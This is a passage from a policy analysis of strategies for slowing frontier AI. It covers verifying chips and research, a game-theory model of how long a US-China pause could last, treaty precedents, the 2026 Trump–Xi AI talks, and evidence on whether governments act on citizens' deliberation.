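| Re-running a sample of declared work | Whether a data centre's records are true | Needs a computer that both sides trust |

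The slow data links are the most attractive of these. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions only need to receive and send text. Inspectors could allow a group of 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The group could then serve users but would be little use in a large training run, and the inspectors would not have to read any code.

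Most of the other methods needed years of research, but Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because inspectors inside a data centre can often do without the missing technology. Governments may not let inspectors in, however. The Chatham House paper argues that China couldn't, and American companies hesitate to give full access even to evaluators they chose themselves.

### Checking research

Research is much harder to check than chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the 2025 draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

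A ban could still work. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need researchers, and Scher estimates that those who matter at the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of. Criminal penalties would deter many of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

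His paper lists 28 possible measures, five of which aren't really verification. Several have been used in other fields for decades. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could include both, and could offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Other precedents are weaker. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

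Governments could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than they could decently monitor people. But a copied system is much easier to hide than a laboratory full of scientists, especially if it can run on ordinary hardware. This is a reason to reach an agreement before such systems are widespread.

All three papers share an author or an employer with the draft agreement, so they are not an independent assessment of whether it would work, but they do describe the gaps openly. On their evidence, two cooperative governments could check declared chips now, but would have much less confidence about undeclared chips and very little about small research projects.

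### How much checking is enough?

No inspection scheme would catch everything. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how good it has to be. His November preprint models a leader and a follower who may agree to pause. Suppose that, before any monitoring costs, their choices are worth this much to either of them:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
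| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this model, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. The payoffs depend on assumptions about danger, cost and control, including a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause and a 40% chance if both race. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from cheaper development.

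A side gets 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other side fails to respond in time. If the other side finds out within the response window, it restarts its own programme, because waiting would leave it with only 0.6, and both return to a race worth 1.0.

The least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable follows in a few steps.

1. Let *m* be the strength of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month while a country cheats, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*).
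2. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not. On average that is 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*).
3. Cheating doesn't pay if this average is no more than the 2.5 for keeping the agreement. So e^(−*mw*) must be at most 1.5/2.2.
4. Taking logarithms, *m* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, which is 0.383/*w*.

Gan also assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. A country will join only if the resulting payoff, 2.5 − 27*m*, is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so *m* can be no more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

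The United States and China can reach an agreement only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that both will accept. That requires 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27, where *w* is the response window in months, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. With a shorter window, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the value of the pause.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

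The pause freezes both countries' AI systems, but in Gan's model the countries can keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore has more chips than one that starts on the first day, and takes less time to catch up with the frozen leader. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to respond to cheating, even though the gap between the two countries' AI looks the same.

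| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the window falls below 6.9 months, at month 18.9, racing is worth more to each country than a pause with adequate monitoring. By month 24, monitoring reduces the value of the pause from the original 2.5 to 0.70. Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months.

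The agreement's end date depends heavily on the assumptions. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't start at all if monitoring costs twice as much. It ends at month 10.9 if either the complying country needs two months to restart its programme after finding a cheat or computing power doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can check it, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

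Because growing computing power shortens the window, the obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well as training. The researchers' proposal to stop producing chips that can train frontier models therefore looks more useful than it did when considered only as a pause. It would also require more from the countries and companies that make chips.

In the model, a deal is also easier while one country is clearly ahead. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. But a leader that insists on its advantage can spoil the deal. Gan's example gives the countries equal shares of control if they race. If the leader would instead get 60% in a race, the follower gains so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. Washington would therefore have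 to persuade Beijing that a pause was a fair bargain even though it froze China in second place.

### What the game leaves out

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The more useful result is that a pause can become harder to sustain even if everyone keeps to it.

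In this game, "enough" monitoring means only enough to deter cheating. At the minimum level on the first day, inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is just enough to make cheating a bad bet for a government with these payoffs. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which won't reassure people who fear that a single secret project could end in catastrophe. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times as much monitoring as either side would accept.

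Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium even with monitoring, because monitoring only turns the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. They would still need a reason to trust each other enough to start slowing down.

The threat to restart the race can also fail if racing is too dangerous. Gan bases his physical model on a scenario in which a full race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than return to the race, so the follower has nothing to fear from getting caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With these numbers, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If both leaders came to believe the gravest warnings about AI, they would want a pause more, but their threats to end it would be less believable.

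Another doubtful assumption is that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after the scheduled restart. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

Gan's most important omission is the secrets that monitoring exposes, since Gan counts only the resources it takes. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how good its security is, or what the military uses it for. That exposure may matter more than the resources to Beijing, and probably to Washington. It could rule out a deal that looks acceptable in the game, unless something like the slow data links can reassure one side without exposing the other's secrets.

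### What two earlier treaties needed

Rivals have agreed to intrusive checks before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was signed six years after formal talks opened in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and returned in 1985. If Washington and Beijing had begun formal negotiations in September 2026 and taken as long, they would sign in 2032, three years later than Plan A assumes.

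The INF Treaty was unusually easy to check because it banned a whole class of missiles. Even one was a violation, so inspectors didn't have to decide whether a country had too many. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 in front of each other's inspectors, and allowed visits at short notice. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

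An AI agreement can't copy that simple rule if people are to keep using existing models, because the banned activity would take place on permitted chips in permitted buildings. If the permitted chips could only run existing models, inspectors would only have to look for the wrong type of chip, which would bring the rule closer to the INF's.

The treaty also shows how slowly a state may respond to cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. The five-year delay was tolerable because a few extra missiles didn't give Russia a decisive advantage. In Gan's game, a state has about seven months to complete its whole response.

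The Montreal Protocol took longer to reach, counting from the first scientific warning. Two chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits, and in 1987 they signed the Protocol. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and countries had to report how much they produced, imported and exported.

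Scientists could also check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere, a method no government controlled. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nobody had to inspect a Chinese factory to discover the problem. But a secret training run releases nothing that a laboratory in another country could measure, and its electricity use looks much like that of any other computing.

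Negotiators would also have to settle how an AI agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that sets criteria for ending the treaty itself. Most only say how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out when AI development would be safe enough to resume. This would give the adjudicator Anthropic asked for time to do its job, and let governments sign before they agree on the criteria for resuming.

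A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the remaining members could respond before an outsider overtook them. The notice period will need to change if construction gets faster.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first formal dialogue on AI of Trump's second term. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.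 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected.

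Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without a human involved, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it doesn't mention the military or record an agreement. The White House had put a narrower version in writing in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

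Trump went further on 20 November, saying he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. At the summit, Trump had said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

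The two governments have therefore agreed to talk about risk, but not to slow down. Each could warn the other about accidents, exchange testing methods and keep humans in charge of its weapons while still training its next model as fast as possible. The guardrails could include a limit on development, but neither leader has said so. Bessent said in the same interview that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

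The talks may still make a slowdown more feasible. An incident channel lets officials ask whether a suspicious event was an accident, which could prevent a false alarm from ending an agreement. Exchanging test methods might eventually give both sides a shared way to recognise a dangerous model. INF inspectors also relied on notifications and technical definitions that officials had to work out in detail. But the 2026 talks have not yet produced anything an inspector could check.

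### A trial before a treaty

The easiest way to learn whether the two countries could check each other is to try it on a small scale. Each could declare one civilian data centre and let the other's inspectors count its chips and slow its outside data links for a few months. The trial wouldn't require either country to slow AI development, so a refusal would suggest that secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the fear of falling behind.

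Verification researchers could also test how often the methods work by having one team try to hide a large training run among ordinary work on a set of chips while another team tries to find it. Repeated trials would estimate the detection rate, which Gan had to assume, and the cost of each trial would help replace his figure of 27.

The response window is already partly measurable. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Gan assumes six. This gap matters less than how much of China's progress depends on learning from American models, because a follower that relies on its own research catches a paused leader much sooner. If Chinese developers keep pace after American companies make their models harder to copy, the window is probably shorter than the 12 months Gan's example starts with.

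Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Putting the military agreement in a joint text would show that they can commit to a rule about using AI. A commitment to slow down would have to specify what to limit, such as training runs or new chips, and who may come and count it.

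## Will institutions adopt faster deliberation and act on it?

A parliament that wants to speed up deliberation with a citizens' assembly needs the cooperation of ministers, civil servants and party leaders, most of whom can do their jobs without one. They can stop the assembly before it starts, let it lapse, or ignore its recommendations.

| Hurdle | Who can block it | Why they might |
|---|---|---|
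| An institution starts using a process | The responsible minister, or the officials who control money and contracts | Cost, a shortage of staff, or a decision the government has already made |
| It keeps using it | A new government, or whoever sets the next budget | The process belongs to a predecessor or a rival party |
| It acts on the result | Ministers, either chamber of parliament, or voters in a referendum | Loss of discretion, expense, party competition, or no legal duty to respond |

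The earlier worked example gave each institution a 15% chance of adopting a faster process and heeding it, but did not account for institutions that later stop using the process. If only half of the adopters still use it when an important question arrives, the chance falls from 15% to 7.5%.

### Getting an institution to start

Governments start deliberative processes fairly often. Ovadya notes in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* that they have run hundreds, from small towns up to the European Union. Stanford University's online deliberation platform began with small pilots in 2018 and had drawn more than 30,000 participants by December 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). The participant count doesn't show how many decisions changed.

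Taiwan's best-known public deliberation process, vTaiwan, combines online opinion mapping with public meetings. It depended on a willing minister from the beginning. Volunteers from g0v, a group of civic-minded programmers, launched it in 2014 after protesters occupied the parliament over a trade agreement with China and a cabinet minister asked the group for help. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the government usually had to sponsor an issue, or at least approve of action on it, before vTaiwan would proceed. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung noted in 2022 that the government could also refuse to discuss an issue there.

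When officials did want an answer, the process could be very quick, even without an AI mediator. On 1 February 2015 vTaiwan opened a discussion of a new type of company for start-ups, many of which were registering abroad. A draft law reached the legislature on 1 May, and a bipartisan committee approved it on 1 June.

Many public bodies would struggle to start even with a willing minister. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that institutions lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to govern them. Weinberg describes how a purchase goes wrong. An office with few technical staff writes a specification, and the vendor interprets it liberally. The contract's accountability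 clauses turn out to be unenforceable, and the office either waives its right to audit the software or uses that right badly. The office also has no international standard for judging which tools are sound.

Officials have good reason to hesitate, because AI can omit or distort what participants said. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary could fold those into "community impact" or drop them, and no reader of the summary would know. vTaiwan's volunteers had a similar problem when they used AI to remove emotional language from participants' comments about fraud. It changed a slang word for "driver" to "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. Weinberg wants participants to check every AI summary before it goes to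 decision-makers, which is sensible but uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Institutions can sometimes overcome a lack of capacity. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitter land-use dispute, which he thinks no local government could have managed before.

### Keeping it going

vTaiwan started well and then faded. Audrey Tang and the other contributors to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* acknowledge that participation fell when the pandemic interrupted face-to-face meetings, that the process demanded a great deal of volunteers, and that nothing obliged the government to respond. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, quotes a harsher judgement from Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create vTaiwan. He said that the government hadn't used it for any major decision since 2018, and that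 because officials needn't adopt its recommendations, "legislators don't take it seriously".

By 2025 vTaiwan had no direct government support, five to seven active volunteers, and about 50 participants at a typical event. The volunteers told People Powered that AI saves them a lot of work on analysis and reports. This has therefore helped vTaiwan survive, but it hasn't led ministers to take part again.

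The Taiwanese government kept public participation but let go of the more demanding process, in which people had to work out a position together. It put more effort into Join, its own simpler petition platform, which roughly half the population has used at some point, according to Plurality.

Citizens' assemblies have lasted better in Ireland, even without a permanent body. Its parliament set up a constitutional convention in 2012, and later governments convened assemblies on abortion, gender equality, biodiversity and drug use. Each needed a new parliamentary resolution, so any government could have stopped. Irish politicians kept convening them, which suggests they found them useful. One likely reason is that abortion divided their own parties, and ministers are more willing to give up some discretion when every choice will lose them votes.

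In February 2019, the parliament of East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, voted unanimously for a decree creating a standing citizens' council. Its 24 members serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects, convenes a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot to deliberate on each, and tracks what happens to the recommendations. A future majority that wanted to end the arrangement would have to repeal the decree publicly, which is harder than letting funding lapse. However, the region governs matters such as schools and care homes, and it has no AI developers to regulate.

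### What counts as acting on a recommendation?

In *Plurality*, Tang and the other contributors write that vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, "80% of which led to legislative action". *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* gives a different figure, 26 pieces of legislation. Both could be right, since one issue can lead to several laws, but *Plurality* doesn't match its issues to laws, so readers can't check the percentage. The number of participants is also uncertain. The usual figure is 200,000, which *Plurality* gives as peak users and People Powered gives as names on a mailing list. vTaiwan's coordinator, Peter Cui, says the group has no concrete data on how many policies its work has directly shaped.

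The dispute over Uber shows how broad the term "legislative action" can be. In 2015 more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements about ride-sharing, and a two-hour public meeting refined the results. A draft bill went to parliament, and according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, many of the proposals passed. In December 2016 the legislature also raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million (about $780,000), from a range of NT$50,000 to NT$150,000. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reported the company's complaint that no country fined unlicensed ride-sharing more heavily. Uber suspended its service two months later, then returned using licensed rental cars. A count of new laws would include the fine as action on ride-sharing, whether or not the people who voted in 2015 had wanted it.

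The 80% figure also comes from an unusual set of questions. If vTaiwan mostly took up issues that a ministry had agreed to act on, we would expect a high rate of action, and we could infer little from it about how legislators would treat advice they hadn't asked for.

Rival counts of what happened to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate's proposals differ even more. In October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot began to work out how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament, or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals in June 2020, and he rejected three within days. A climate law followed in August 2021.

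The government said it was carrying out more than 100 of the proposals in full or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre judged in March 2021 that only about 10% had survived intact and the government had dropped more than half. The participants rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Most of the disagreement over how much France adopted from its Citizens' Convention for Climate is about proposals adopted in part. For example, the convention proposed ending domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. A minister can count that as a success, while a participant can count it as a refusal because many of the busiest routes fall between the two limits. Neither count shows what the government would have done without the convention.

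### Which proposals governments choose

The best systematic evidence on uptake comes from Spanish towns. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes that ran between 2007 and 2011. These included participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money, as well as strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. The researchers drew the processes at random from a larger list and took at most 20 proposals from each. In 2014 they used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to the proposals. They counted a proposal as a failure if it was formally accepted but never acted on.

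The towns had carried out 35% of the proposals in full, modified or partly carried out about 31%, and rejected or abandoned a similar share. So even in a careful study, the uptake rate is either 35% or about two thirds, depending on whether partial adoption counts. The 30% in the worked example is close to the lower figure, but it refers to whole processes, and a town can accept one proposal from an assembly and reject another.

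Font and colleagues then estimated how each feature of a proposal changed its chances when the other features stayed the same.

| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully support it | 46% |
| At least one of them doesn't | 17% |
| It fits existing policy | 42% |
| It challenges existing policy | 26% |
| It comes from participatory budgeting | 51% |
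| It comes from another kind of process | 30% |

Expensive proposals also did worse, and proposals with outside funding did better. A town's size, wealth, previous experience of participation and official participation plan had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the idea that institutions respond better to the public with practice, but 25 towns in one country are too few to rule it out.

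Font and colleagues conclude that local governments listen selectively, favoring cheap proposals that match what they already prefer, and that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway. They warn that their figures may be too generous, because badly run processes leave fewer records and local officials supplied much of the information. Most of the proposals were also modest, such as a walking trail from a castle. Recommendations about powerful AI systems would usually cost more and be more disruptive, and the table suggests that governments would reject more of them.

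The design of the process did make some difference. Proposals from processes with facilitators, good information and outside specialists had a 45% chance of being carried out in full. This may be because good deliberation persuades officials, or because officials who already intend to listen pay for good deliberation. Font and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, giving an uninterested town council better software won't make it listen.

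### Ireland's referendums

Ireland is the strongest case of deliberation leading to major change. Its constitutional convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed, and parliament passed a new abortion law that December.

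Irish voters have also rejected proposals that came out of public deliberation. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against letting people as young as 21 stand for president, a proposal that also came out of the convention. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality, with 68% voting against the one on the definition of the family and 74% against the one on care. The assembly had wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support carers, but the government weakened the wording to say only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. The care vote is therefore poor evidence of how voters would have received the assembly's own proposal.

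Other recommendations never reached the voters. The convention favoured lowering the voting age to 16. The government agreed to hold a referendum on it, but decided in 2015 not to. A list of Ireland's referendums leaves out such cases, so it makes the assemblies look more influential than they were.

### Has deliberation changed a decision about AI?

Taiwan has the most promising example. In March 2024, when scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities to sell fake investments, its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss how to protect the integrity of information online. It selected about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They spent a day in small online groups on Stanford's platform, discussing measures such as making social media companies verify who pays for advertisements.

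The cabinet approved a bill in May, and the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act became law in July. It makes large advertising platforms verify their advertisers and requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated images of people. The process took about four months from assembly to law, compared with a European average of 17 months for the legislative stage alone.

The assembly's contribution is harder to judge. The ministry that convened it already wanted stronger rules, the public was angry about fraud, and a 2023 law had introduced similar requirements for investment advertisements. Font and colleagues would therefore expect a government to accept such measures. Cui told People Powered that lawmakers mostly set aside human rights concerns because people had lost so much money. vTaiwan held its own discussion of those concerns in December 2024, five months after the act became law.

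In March 2025 vTaiwan presented the results of an event on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission. Cui says that some of the event's feedback made it into the commission's recommendations on the country's draft AI Basic Act, but he doesn't claim that vTaiwan changed the text of the act, which the legislature passed that December. Belgium's government asked 60 randomly chosen citizens about AI in early 2024, too late to affect the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had settled the previous December.

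No clear case has emerged from 2025 or 2026 of public deliberation changing a binding decision about AI, though there may be one among the 150 or more local examples Chwalisz cites. She is less hopeful about AI developers' own experiments. According to DemNext, some of these used narrow samples or excluded people who knew nothing about AI.

### Where the months go

In the hospital example, a much shorter assembly cut the total time by only a fifth, and an even shorter one would not save much more. Suppose a decision takes 24 months, including 6 months of deliberation. Making deliberation ten times faster cuts it to 0.6 months and the total to 18.6 months, a saving of 22.5%.

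Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If deliberation takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

With *p* = 0.25 and *s* = 10, the factor is 1.29. Even if deliberation took no time, it would be only 1.33.

Ireland's abortion decision divided its time in almost exactly these proportions. The citizens' assembly spent weekends on the subject from November 2016 to April 2017, and the law passed in December 2018. Deliberation took five of those roughly 25 months. The rest went on the assembly's report, a parliamentary committee, a referendum campaign and drafting the law. An assembly ten times faster would have saved four and a half months.

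France's second national convention, on the end of life, waited even longer for a decision, and better software could not have prevented the delay. The convention reported in April 2023, and most members favoured some form of assisted dying. A bill was halfway through the National Assembly in June 2024 when Macron dissolved parliament, and deputies had to start again. They passed a new version in May 2025, but the Senate still had to consider it.

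Uptake is often a better target than speed. An institution that takes one question at a time and spends 24 months on each would deal with five in ten years. If it acted on 30% of them, 1.5 decisions would reflect the public's advice. With tenfold faster deliberation, it would deal with about 6.5 questions and act on 1.9. Raising uptake to 39% at the original speed would achieve the same. Raising it to 51%, the rate for participatory budgeting in Spain, would result in about 2.6 such decisions.

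This comparison favours uptake a little too much, because it treats an answer as equally valuable whenever it arrives. A rule about a specific AI capability loses value with every month of delay. The comparison also assumes that the institution can't work on two questions at once.

### Making a government respond

A duty to reply is the mildest remedy. On Taiwan's Join platform, the relevant agencies must discuss any proposal with at least 5,000 supporters and give a reasoned answer. By June 2022 people had made 13,853 proposals, of which 289 (about 2%) had reached the threshold. One, from a group of businesswomen, sought to lift restrictions on menstrual cups. It gained 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that the authorities' replies tended to be thorough and genuine, but petitioners had little real discussion with one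 another.

Madrid's online platform had no such success. Noveck reports that of the 28,000 proposals its residents had submitted since 2015, one became policy. She doesn't give a figure for Join, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the duty to reply contributes. vTaiwan's volunteers, who have no right to a reply through their own process, put a proposal about the fraud law on Join, which suggests the duty may help. The proposal passed the threshold, and the volunteers expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

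The Irish government promised to answer each of the constitutional convention's reports within four months, and the parliament of East Belgium must discuss its assemblies' recommendations in public and explain any it rejects. Neither commitment requires politicians to accept the recommendations. Explaining a refusal still has some value because, as Font and colleagues point out, a government may have good reasons to refuse, and citizens can judge those reasons only if they hear them. East Belgium has held only a few assemblies, on subjects such as nursing care, inclusive education and housing, so it's too early to calculate a reliable rate of adoption.

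A guaranteed vote in parliament would force politicians to take a public position. Macron's promise came close to this, but he could decide for himself what "without filter" meant. Paris has a firmer arrangement. Its permanent citizens' assembly can draft a bill for the city council, which passed the first one, on homelessness, in 2024. One city bill isn't much evidence, and a majority party can always vote a proposal down.

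Governments can also promise a referendum, as British Columbia's did before its citizens' assembly on electoral reform first met in 2004. When the assembly recommended a new voting system, the government kept its promise and put the proposal to voters unchanged, which the French and Irish governments often failed to do with citizens' proposals. In 2005, 58% of voters supported the new system, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old one stayed.

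A promised referendum can also fail before anyone votes. Macron agreed to hold one on the French convention's proposal to put environmental protection into the constitution, but the two chambers of parliament first had to agree on identical wording. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, objected to the word "guarantees", and the government gave up in July 2021. Referendums are also too slow and expensive for technical rules that need frequent revision.

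Handing over money in advance has the best statistical record, judging by participatory budgeting in the Spanish towns. The town has already committed the money, and residents often help oversee how officials spend it. The Swiss city of Winterthur combines this approach with selection by lot. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes its 2023–24 round, in which 37 residents chose among 56 cultural projects shortlisted from 134 applications. A government could let citizens allocate part of its AI research budget in the same way. Letting them decide whether to license a frontier model would be harder, because it would require new legal powers and someone would have to answer for the consequences.

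All of these arrangements take some discretion away from politicians, and stronger ones take more. A minister who would have to hold a referendum on an assembly's advice has a good reason not to convene the assembly. So the arrangements that help most with the third hurdle also raise the first. East Belgium's unanimous vote and British Columbia's promise show that politicians sometimes bind themselves anyway, but in both places they did so before they knew what the citizens would recommend. For AI, that favours legislating a duty to respond now, while few parties have fixed positions on the questions an assembly might take up.

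### Measuring uptake properly

A government could test this fairly cheaply. A parliament could list twenty forthcoming decisions about AI in public services and record what the responsible ministry intended to do about each. It would then choose ten at random for a six-week deliberation and leave the rest to the ordinary process. Half of the ten ministries would have a legal duty to reply within two months, and half would not. Independent researchers would follow every recommendation for three years, using rules for "full" and "partial" adoption fixed at the start to avoid later disputes. Weinberg suggests using AI to match recommendations to later decisions and publish the results, which would make the tracking cheaper.

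Ten deliberations would be too few for precise estimates, but they would provide a statement of the government's intentions before the citizens spoke, which existing records lack. Researchers could then set aside the recommendations a ministry already planned to follow and study the ones it disliked. In the Spanish towns, proposals without full official support had a 17% chance of full implementation. If a duty to reply left that figure unchanged, faster deliberation would mostly give governments quicker recommendations to do what they already wanted. If the figure doubled and the total time fell by several months, the case for starting with deliberation would be much stronger than it is today.

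## What happens when each strategy is only half-adopted?

Half-adoption has been the normal result so far. OpenAI paused in September while its rivals continued, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI but not to slow it, and Spanish towns fully carried out about a third of their residents' proposals. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends partly on what each does when only partly adopted. A plan can fall short of full adoption in four ways.

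| | Slowing AI | Faster deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Key actors stay out | The leader stops and its rivals carry on | The institutions with power over AI never ask the public |
| Members cheat | A party that promised to pause trains a model in secret | A government asks for advice it doesn't intend to use |
| The rules cover only part of the activity | A limit on training leaves developers free to improve their algorithms or buy chips | Citizens may discuss AI in schools but not how fast companies develop it |
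| The arrangement ends early | Work resumes before the safeguards are ready | A new government drops the process before acting on the results |

If one party secretly cheats on a pause, the honest party is in much the same position as a leader that pauses alone, except that it doesn't know it is alone. The lone pause is therefore the best example to start with.

### How long a lone leader stays ahead

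If the leader stops when a rival is six months behind, Gan estimates that the rival will take about twelve months to catch up, rather than six. The rival progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

In a simplified version with constant speeds, suppose the gap starts at 6 months of progress at the leader's former pace. Each month, the follower's own research closes 0.2 of a month, and learning closes 13.3% of the remaining gap.

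1. When the leader stops, learning contributes 0.8 and research 0.2. The follower moves at 1.0, the same speed at which it kept pace before.
2. When the gap is down to 3, learning contributes 0.4, and the follower moves at 0.6.
3. Near the end there is almost nothing left to learn, so it moves at 0.2.

If *G* is the gap at the start, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the share of the gap that learning closes each month, the time to catch up is

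*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

With these numbers, *T* is about 12 months. The follower closes the first half of the gap in under four months and needs more than eight for the second half.

Nobody has measured how much a real follower learns from the leader. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and estimates that this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress in the full model. If it accounted for only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months.

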